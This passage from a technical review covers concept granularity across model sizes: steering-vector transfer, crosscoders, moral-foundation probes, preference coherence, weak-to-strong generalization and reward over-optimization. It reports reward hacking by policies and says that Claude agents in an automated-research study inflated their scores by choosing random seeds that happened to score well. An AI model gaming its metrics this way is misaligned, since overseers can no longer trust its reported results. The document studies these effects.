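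Fitted affine maps then carried the direction into three larger models, with a strength tuned for each:

| Parameters | Text saved on 400 mathematics problems | Change in accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30% | −7.0 points |
| 8 billion | 32% | −3.2 points |
| 30 billion | 30% | −5.4 points |
| 235 billion | 35% | −5.6 points |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers slightly longer, so the shortening comes from this particular direction. This direction also worked better in the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models than one built from each model's own activations by simple subtraction.

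Vitenko then tried to read the larger models' activations through the small model. He mapped each activation into the small model's space, had the small model describe it, rebuilt it from the description and mapped it back. Describing and rebuilding the small model's own activations keeps 0.632 of the variance. The full route keeps only 0.334 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.386 for the 30-billion-parameter model.

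Most of the loss comes from putting the activation into words, since the maps alone, with no text in between, keep 0.584 and 0.686. The descriptions are also mostly about the text that both models read, and contain very little that is specific to the larger model. When Vitenko instead described the *small* model's own activation on the same text and mapped the reconstruction into the larger model, the result matched the larger model's activation almost as well (0.318 and 0.374).

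### Pushing behaviour and covering the right cases

When a steering vector transfers successfully, the larger model has a direction that moves its behaviour in the intended way, but that direction may not separate the cases a person would want separated. Separating them requires good precision and recall on cases where the distinction matters.

The checking direction, for example, suppresses both useful and redundant checks, though people would want a model to drop only the redundant ones. Vitenko labelled 43,539 episodes of self-checking in the 1.7-billion-parameter model by asking for its answer before and after each one. Only 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. He built one direction from the useful checks and another from the redundant ones, and the two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. The suppression of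 useful checks may be why accuracy falls on hard problems at every model size.

This problem came from the steering direction rather than the small model's concepts. A probe on the small model's activations could tell useful from redundant checks with an AUROC of 0.75, so the activations contained at least part of the finer distinction, but the steering direction didn't include it. Using a second probe to switch off steering before useful checks didn't help, because it let through even more redundant ones.

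So a coarse direction can come from a model with finer concepts, and it stays coarse when moved to another model. The 235-billion-parameter model may well be better at identifying which checks are worth making, but adding the same vector at every paragraph break doesn't use that ability.

### Searching for features that only one model has

Stitches start from the small model's features, so they are badly suited to finding features that only the larger model has. A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once, is better for this. Each of its latents has one decoder vector for model A and another for model B. If a latent's vector is long for A and close to zero for B, the latent helps reconstruct only A's activations and may be exclusive to A.

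Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared latents, because a latent that helps with both models reduces the training error more than a latent that helps with only one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that these crosscoders overestimate shared structure when the two models' activations differ substantially. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter the bias by reserving some latents for each model. On artificial data where the exclusive concepts were known, this method found more of them but usually produced more false positives.

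Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. To check whether such latents were exclusive to one model, they sent each latent's direction through a stitch and steered the other model with it. If the behaviour didn't carry over, they counted the latent as exclusive.

That tests representations, which Jiralerspong and Bricken distinguish from concepts. Llama can describe the Party's positions accurately without having a matching direction for them. Most of the exclusive latents also corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour.

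Dictionary size matters here, as it does for ordinary SAEs. With 5% of latents reserved for each model, the crosscoder learned separate Qwen latents for positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. With 1% or 3%, it learned the broad latent but missed some of the specific ones. Even at 5%, the specific ones didn't appear in every training run.

The two models are also about the same size and come from different families. A crosscoder fitted to a small and a large Pythia model would be more relevant to granularity. If the larger model splits a concept, several latents exclusive to it should together fire on the same text as one latent in the small model. As with SAEs, researchers would still need to use a probe to check that the small model lacked those distinctions.

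## Moral concepts in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters

Few of the concepts in the experiments so far are moral values. The most direct evidence on those comes from studies that use Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. It holds that moral judgement draws on several separate concerns, or foundations, and the current version has six. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gives an example of someone violating each, from a set of scenarios that psychologists have tested on a representative sample of Americans:

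| Foundation | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Care / harm | A boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness / cheating | A student copies a classmate's exam answers |
| Loyalty / betrayal | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority / subversion | A girl takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders |
| Sanctity / degradation | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it |
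| Liberty / oppression | A man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party |

The theory also sorts the foundations into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together.

Six categories are a coarse division of morality, but researchers can use them to ask whether a small model separates the six or has only one general concept of moral content.

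### Measuring the angle between moral concepts

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe per moral foundation on two OLMo-2 models, the 1B (1.5 billion parameters) and the 7B (7.3 billion). She trained each probe on 32 pairs of sentences, each made up of one sentence that involved the foundation and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

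A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations, so the cosine similarity between two probes' directions indicates how much the two concepts overlap. If all the cosines are near 1, the six probes have found the same direction and the model has a single detector for moral content. Reblitz-Richardson calls this collapse. In isolation, the cosines are near 0 and the six directions are unrelated. In integration, the cosines are between these extremes and the directions are distinct but partly overlap.

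The moral directions partly aligned with one another. In a middle layer of the 1B model, the average cosine between them was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. The directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, topic and sentiment, averaged only 0.013 when probed in the same way.

If each moral direction consists of a part common to all six and a part of its own, and all these parts are perpendicular, then the cosine between any two directions equals the common part's share of the squared length. A cosine of 0.26 would then mean that about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common and three quarters is specific to the foundation. The common part may not be specifically moral, because moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged and the study had no control set of sentences that were emotional but not moral.

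The 7B model's geometry was similar, with an average cosine of 0.24 at the same relative depth. Across all layers, the averages ran from 0.19 to 0.24 in the 7B model and from 0.22 to 0.27 in the 1B model. The larger model may separate the foundations slightly more, but the difference is small compared with the effect of training, which lowered the 1B model's average from 0.34 to 0.29 between steps 5,000 and 36,000.

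Model size had a clearer effect on robustness. The 7B model's probes tolerated about twice as much added noise before failing, which would fit the general finding that probes are more accurate in larger models. But Reblitz-Richardson warns that such comparisons partly measure how large a model's activations are.

The angles also don't show that either model distinguishes care from fairness well. Each probe only had to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so two probes could point in different directions just because sentences about cruelty and sentences about cheating use different words. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the 7B model's activations on moral sentences without using the foundation labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations, with adjusted mutual information peaking at 0.03 out of 1.

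The theory's two groups of foundations didn't show up in the angles either. This is weak evidence against the grouping, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, too few for a test to reach the usual 5% significance level.

### What a dilemma has in common with its two foundations

Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The test included 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 possible pairs of the six foundations. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe to distinguish its dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

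These probes had an average accuracy of 94.2%, but each probe's score is its best result from 16 layers, on only eight test sentences. Random guessing would average about 80% on the same measure if guesses at different layers were independent.

The probes' directions are more informative. Suppose that care is the direction (1, 0, 0), authority is (0, 1, 0), and the direction for dilemmas between them is (0.24, 0.24, 0.94), which has a length of about 1. The part that care and authority can account for is (0.24, 0.24, 0), and its squared length is

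0.24² + 0.24² ≈ 0.12.

The care and authority foundations explain 12% of the dilemma direction, and no mixture of the two can produce the other 88%. If the dilemma were an equal mixture of them, its direction would be (0.71, 0.71, 0) and they would explain all of it.

Real foundation directions aren't perpendicular, so the actual calculation first removes their overlap. Using the best layer for each pair, it gives these averages:

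| Share of the dilemma direction explained by | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The two foundations in conflict | 12% | 9% |
| Two foundations not involved in the dilemma | 4% | 3% |

The two foundations in conflict explain more of the model's representation of a dilemma than a mismatched pair does, so the overlap is real. Adding the other four foundations raises the share explained only from 9% to 11%, averaged over all layers of the 1B model. Taken at face value, this means that the directions for all six foundations capture little of how the model represents a conflict between two of them, and that a few broad moral categories would miss most of it.

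But the low overlap could have simpler explanations. The foundation sentences are plain statements, while the dilemmas are short narratives. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this difference in style probably accounts for much of the unexplained part. The directions are also noisy, since each dilemma probe fitted about 2,000 weights to 16 pairs of sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the 7B model's foundation directions from a second dataset, 30 of the psychologists' scenarios. The old and new directions for the *same* foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Squared, these values mean that a foundation's direction from one dataset explains less than 5% of its direction from the other, which is a smaller share than a dilemma's components explain of the dilemma's direction. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second dataset had only five scenarios per foundation and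 the method of estimating directions was different. Still, a low share is clearly possible without any new concept.

The two foundations in a dilemma contributed about equally to the explained part. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents the tension between them rather than a verdict. A useful control would be sentences that involve both foundations without conflict, such as one about a nurse who relieves a patient's pain by following protocol. If these sentences had the same direction as the dilemmas, the unexplained part would have little to do with conflict.

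### Finer divisions that the six probes would miss

Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend with model size, and 32 pairs per foundation give only rough estimates of the directions. A more basic problem, as with the safety probes, is that each probe can detect only the category it was given.

Suppose the 7B model has separate concepts for physical cruelty and humiliation, while the 1B model has one concept for both. A care probe would separate harmful from neutral sentences in either model, and its angles to the other five probes could be the same in both. So we would expect similar geometry at 1B and 7B whether or not the larger model had finer moral concepts.

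The psychologists' scenarios already label emotional and physical harm separately. Researchers could use those labels for a better test, the parent-and-child test proposed earlier for dishonesty, with harm as the parent category.

### Looking inside a foundation with sparse autoencoders

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used SAEs to look for narrower concepts within five of the foundations, leaving out liberty. They first computed a direction for each foundation by averaging a model's activations on about 200 moral violations and subtracting the average for breaches of social convention. At every fourth layer, they picked the ten latents whose directions were most similar to the foundation's. GPT-5.1 described each latent based on the web text that activated it most strongly, and psychologists and computer science students checked the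 descriptions.

Many of the latents were much narrower than a moral foundation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one care latent responded to condemnations of bullying and coercion, and another to definitions of empathy and compassion. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, care latents responded to public health and safety and to nurturing language about learners, and several authority latents responded to the founding of institutions.

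Yu and colleagues report that care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divides into latents for physical suffering and latents for emotional distress. The six probes would miss such a split, but the evidence for it is weak. The latent they cite for emotional distress appears in their own list as an authority latent for organizational management. Some other entries have little to do with morality, such as an authority latent that responds to job titles containing "assistant". The selection method makes such entries likely because it takes the ten latents most similar to each direction, however weak the similarity.

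They also didn't measure whether the narrow latents together cover the care foundation. Without precision and recall, it's hard to tell whether care has split into parts or the method has collected topics that often come up alongside care.

In 17 of 20 steering cases, adding the combined direction of the ten latents changed a model's answers to a moral questionnaire more than adding the foundation's own direction did. The latents therefore affect behaviour as a group, but the test doesn't show that physical suffering and emotional distress have separate effects.

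The SAE analysis cannot separate the effect of model size from that of model family. It covers only four models: Llama-3.1-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 30-billion-parameter model is from a different generation than the other Qwen model and is the only mixture-of-experts model of the four. Its SAE dictionary also had only about 33,000 latents, compared with 131,000 for each of the others, and the smaller dictionary alone could make its moral concepts look coarser.

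In another part of the study, Yu and colleagues did compare model sizes within a family. They tested how well each foundation's direction separated Reddit posts about that foundation from non-moral posts in 14 models, including Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Size made little difference in Llama. In Qwen2.5, the smallest model did best, and the directions in the middle layers of the two larger models often pointed the wrong way. Even the best base model had an average AUROC of only 0.66, so these broad categories are much harder to detect in real posts than in carefully matched sentences.

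This comparison concerns how clearly models represent the five broad categories, not whether they divide them further. But it suggests that the categories are a poor fit for how models represent moral concepts. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models and were also the most similar pair in the middle layer of OLMo-2 1B that Reblitz-Richardson examined. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups fairness with care.

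### Preferences and model size

Larger models also differ from smaller ones in how they weigh moral concerns. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 scenarios. For most developers, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the average American's. They rated violations of loyalty and authority as less serious, and violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious. This difference in weight need not be a difference in granularity, since a larger model could give loyalty less weight and still distinguish kinds of disloyalty as finely as a smaller one.

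A better-known claim is that preferences become more *coherent* with size. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. There were 500 outcomes in all. The researchers then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility for each outcome, which has a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

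P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models made more decisive choices, and a single set of utilities predicted those choices better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Probes also predicted the utilities from the activations more accurately in larger models.

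### Later tests of coherence

Some later work supports the finding that utilities fit models' choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They were about as accurate for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, so this kind of coherence no longer requires a very large model.

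But a model's answers can fit a utility function well on one kind of question and be inconsistent on others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues relied on stated preferences about mostly abstract outcomes, and cites work that found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate a person's preferences in numbers, such as how much the person would pay for an item. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers.

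The most relevant criticism comes from Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*. They rewrote outcomes from the original study in seven versions each, from least to most desirable. A series about freedom of protest, for instance, might run from a total ban to full legal protection. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes and plotted how often the model chose that version. If the model's preferences are coherent, the curve should never fall as the versions become more desirable.

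On average, only 59.5% of curves passed this test. These are some of the results for models without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Prefers the better of two versions | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
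| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family. Turning on reasoning raised the scores in the middle column for all three sizes, to 58%, 74% and 59%, but Mini still did best. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to identify. The test is also strict, because a curve fails if it has a single small dip.

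### Why coherent preferences can be coarse

A model that ignored the differences between the seven versions would score 100% on this test. Its preferences would be perfectly coherent, but much too coarse to distinguish a country that bans protest from one that protects it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well partly because its choices hardly changed from one version to the next.

The same is true of the cycles and utilities in the original study. A model that ranked outcomes only by how many people die would never produce a cycle, although it would treat a murder and a fatal accident alike. A model with finer concepts could distinguish lying, misleading and staying silent, and still have circular preferences among them. A utility is also a single number, so two outcomes with the same utility look identical even if the model represents them quite differently.

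The first column of the table comes closer to measuring granularity, because it shows whether a model can tell two versions of the same outcome apart and rank them correctly. This ability improved with size in the GPT-5.4 family, even though coherence did not. The improvement is only a few percentage points, but the test was probably too easy to show more. Ajayi and colleagues kept only the series that another model, GPT-5.5, could order correctly, which removed many of the subtle distinctions on which larger models would be most likely to do better.

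## Training a larger model on a smaller model's judgements

When a larger model is trained on a smaller model's judgements, a distinction missing from the smaller model's concept of a good answer might also be missing from the larger model's behaviour. Researchers have studied two versions of this setup. In weak-to-strong generalization, the larger model learns directly from the smaller model's labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model, which predicts what people prefer and may be much smaller.

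### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as a stand-in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
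3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20 = 0.6. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its teacher and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Reward modelling here means predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

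| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when the models are close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size pass the labels on |
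| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The improvement on language tasks came from a "confidence loss", which rewards the larger model for keeping its confident predictions when they differ from the smaller model's labels. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models and tried several modifications, but only the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

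Reward modelling is the task closest to human values, and at least part of its low PGR came from how the student learned rather than from the teacher's coarse concept of a good answer. Two changes raised the PGR without altering the teacher's labels. Training the student first on the text of the answers, without indicating which ones people preferred, added 0.1 to 0.2. Stopping training at the best moment added about 0.05, but this is only a diagnostic, because finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues leave the rest of the shortfall unexplained.

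They also suspect that the language tasks were artificially easy, since the students had probably read similar material during pretraining. If a student has already learned a concept, the labels only need to show it which concept to use.

Probes on the student support this. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe on the original large model's activations, fitted with correct labels, reached 72% accuracy. After the model had trained on the teacher's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%. This was better than the student's own answers and not far below the 82% from full training on correct labels.

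### Random mistakes and shared blind spots

Teachers with the same accuracy can have very different effects on the larger model. A group of 100 car sellers from the earlier example might include 50 who are honest, 30 who lie and 20 who mislead without lying. Two teachers could each label 80% of them correctly but make different errors. One distinguishes all three kinds but mislabels a random fifth of each. The other has a coarse concept of dishonesty that covers only lies, so it labels every misleading seller honest.

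| | Noisy teacher | Coarse teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels for honest / lying / misleading sellers | 10 / 6 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| Accuracy of a student that learns each group's most common label | 100% | 80% |
| PGR, if the ceiling is 100% | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the noisy teacher's mistakes, the coarse teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that the student could learn. A student that can recognize misleading sellers can learn to call them honest, as the coarse teacher does.

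Theoretical work agrees that a teacher's flaws can limit its student. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that students can average out a teacher's noise but inherit its systematic errors, however much data they get. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds in a linear model that anything the teacher can't represent limits the student. To match the teacher, the student discards information it could have learned. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), choosing teachers by accuracy can go badly wrong, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent.

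*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) comes closest to testing granularity, because it compares the two models' activations. It proves that the harm comes from what the large model's main directions include but the small model's main directions leave out.

A simplified case shows how a large model can correct some of a small model's errors and copy others. Suppose the correct verdict is 0.8 × lying + 0.6 × misleading. The small model doesn't represent misleading, and it relies on a quirk that the large model doesn't represent, so its labels follow 0.8 × lying + 0.3 × quirk. If the three features are independent and have unit variance, the small model's mean squared error is 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. The large model can't reproduce the quirk, so it learns 0.8 × lying and has an error of 0.6² = 0.36. It is more accurate than the small model but still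 gives no weight to misleading, which it represents and would have learned to use from correct labels.

Xue and colleagues can estimate the overlap from activations alone, without task labels. The estimate tracked students' performance across eight datasets, with 150 small transformers and 52 language models. This is good evidence that what the small model leaves out matters. But the method doesn't identify which concepts are in the overlap, and because it uses only the main directions, it can't distinguish a concept the small model lacks from one it represents weakly.

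Training the student for longer, or on more labels, can make it worse. When the gap in size was large, the students in the reward-modelling experiment often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that in a simple network with plenty of data, the student can correct labels early in training and then lose some of the benefit through overtraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes students that keep a hard skill from pretraining while learning an easier one from the teacher, but may forget the hard skill if training continues too long. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find that in linear regression the student beats the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because it learns too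 little from fewer and picks up the teacher's noise from more.

A larger model can sometimes correct much of the error in the judgements it is trained on. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. Language models are far from meeting those conditions. Still, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, the opposite of what one would expect if extra capacity simply made imitation easier.

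### What the teacher's calibration can and can't do

A teacher is well calibrated if it is right in about 70% of the cases where it is 70% confident. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can't drift far from its teacher's calibration unless it also disagrees with the teacher's predictions. For a yes-or-no task, their bound is

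|C_student − C_teacher| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)),

where C is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero if they are identical. If D is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.10, so a teacher with a gap of 0.15 produces a student with a gap between 0.05 and 0.25. A second bound limits how far the student's error can fall below the teacher's, and it also shrinks with D. The student has to disagree with its teacher in order to beat it, while its training pushes it to agree.

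Yao and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' judgements of harmlessness, using GPT-2 models and Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Better teachers produced more accurate students, but larger students tended to be less well calibrated.

A model can be well calibrated and still have coarse concepts. The coarse teacher of car sellers could give every liar a 0% chance of being honest and everyone else a 71% chance, since 50 of the other 70 sellers are honest. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish honest sellers from misleading ones. A student that copies them exactly will be just as well calibrated and just as unable to tell the two apart. The 71% estimate does at least mark the group in which the teacher's concept is too coarse, which a 100% estimate for all 70 would not do.

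### Filtering the teacher's labels

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict whether the smaller model's label is correct, using that model's last-layer activations. They then train the larger model only on the labels that the network rates most likely to be correct. Training the network requires correct labels, but these can come from a different benchmark.

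These are the average results on five sets of science and common-sense questions, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 13 billion, both OLMo-2 models:

| | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 0 |
| Student without training | 73.8% | 0.81 |
| Student trained on a random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 0.83 |
| Student trained on trusted labels | 80.9% | 0.99 |
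| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 1 |

The table also shows a weakness of PGR, which is 0.81 even for a student that has learned nothing from its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the untrained student. On that scale, the randomly selected labels recover 12% of the possible gain and the trusted labels recover 96%.

With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, the network separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.92. The teacher's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes, so not all of them happened because it lacked a distinction. However, this result is about facts, and the network did worse when the format of the questions changed. Filtering could also remove the wrong labels for misleading sellers, but it wouldn't supply the right ones, so the student would have to classify those sellers on its own.

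In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was again to predict which chat answer people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days.

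That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some chose random seeds that happened to score well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding on tasks not used in the search. One of the leading methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, a difference within the noise.

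Several of the agents' methods rely on the student's own concepts. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a truth direction in the student's activations without using labels, and gives more weight to examples where that direction agrees with the teacher. If the high scores are even roughly right, earlier methods did badly on preferences mainly because they made poor use of the concepts the student already had. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, favours labels that match those of similar examples in the student's activations. This would filter out a teacher's random errors, but not the consistent errors caused by its coarse concepts. For example, if the student groups misleading sellers together and the teacher has given them all the same wrong label, those labels match one another and the method favours them.

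### Reward models and over-optimization

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, then scores new answers. Developers use these scores to train a second model, called the policy. A simpler alternative is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Taking either method too far causes over-optimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls.

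*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured overoptimization without paying for human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from 90,000 of those comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion.

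They measured optimization by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of that number, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon it reverses. The score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

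Both coefficients change smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β falls as the proxy grows. In this invented example, α is 1 for both proxies, while β is 0.25 for the small one and 0.20 for the larger one:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score, small proxy | Gold score, larger proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 0.94 | 1.25 (peak) |
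| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With the small proxy, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" best of ten answers. Its top choice from 100 answers was about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than "A sponge" and the gold model scored much lower. Scores for single questions vary erratically, and from 30,000 answers the proxy chose a passable one about potholes. The proxy doesn't seem to understand the riddle, which is a more basic failure than having a coarse concept of a good answer.

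A larger policy may find more of the cases that a small reward model confuses, but the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimization. They compared only two sizes, though, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites other work in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true ones.

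### Why the true score falls

Random noise explains part of the disappointment but not the fall. If the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, and both follow bell curves, then the expected gain in true quality is

(gain in proxy score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has a true score only 1 point above average. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores still always helps.

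Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the training data, and at those lengths longer answers are no longer always better.

A coarse concept doesn't necessarily make the true score fall. If a reward model gives honest and misleading answers the same score, selection doesn't favour the misleading ones, and answers just stop becoming more honest. The true score falls if misleading answers also do better on something else that the model rewards, such as sounding reassuring. Distribution shift then makes the coarseness more harmful, because optimization produces many more of the cases that were too rare in training for the missing distinction to matter.

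The number of labels sets a separate limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9σ and 300,000 allow 4.2σ. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the predicted dependence on M fitted well at every size.

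The bound holds for any reward model, even one with perfect concepts, so over-optimization alone isn't evidence that a model's concepts are coarse. But the theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of every other's. Concepts are useful because they let a model apply what it learned about one answer to similar answers. The theory omits this effect, so we can't use it to estimate how much finer concepts would help.

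### Size, accuracy and ensembles

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that read two stories and name the better one. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. Among judges that answered directly, training with larger ones led a 4-billion-parameter policy to write better stories, even when the judges were larger than the policy.

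On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered directly. But training with the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a judge's size and its accuracy on ordinary test cases aren't enough to predict how accurate it will remain as the policy changes. The gold model is also imperfect, since it agreed with only 79% of the Reddit votes it was trained on.

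The most suggestive evidence for coarse concepts comes from methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. We would expect this if a small model's concept of quality didn't separate "thorough" from "long". Alternatively, the model may represent both, and length may be easier to learn from the labels. A probe could help distinguish between these explanations.

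*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes using an ensemble of reward models to estimate uncertainty, and Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this can reduce over-optimization. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth. But if all five come from the same small pretrained model, they may all lack the same distinction and therefore make the same errors. An error that remains after averaging could therefore reflect a coarse concept, or a bias in the labels that all five learned from.

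### Separating the possible causes

The best way to find the cause of a failure is to keep the small model fixed and see what repairs it:

| Possible cause | What should repair it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the labels | Several independent labels for each example |
| Too few labels | More labels of the same kind |
| Distribution shift | New labels for the answers that the optimized policy now writes |
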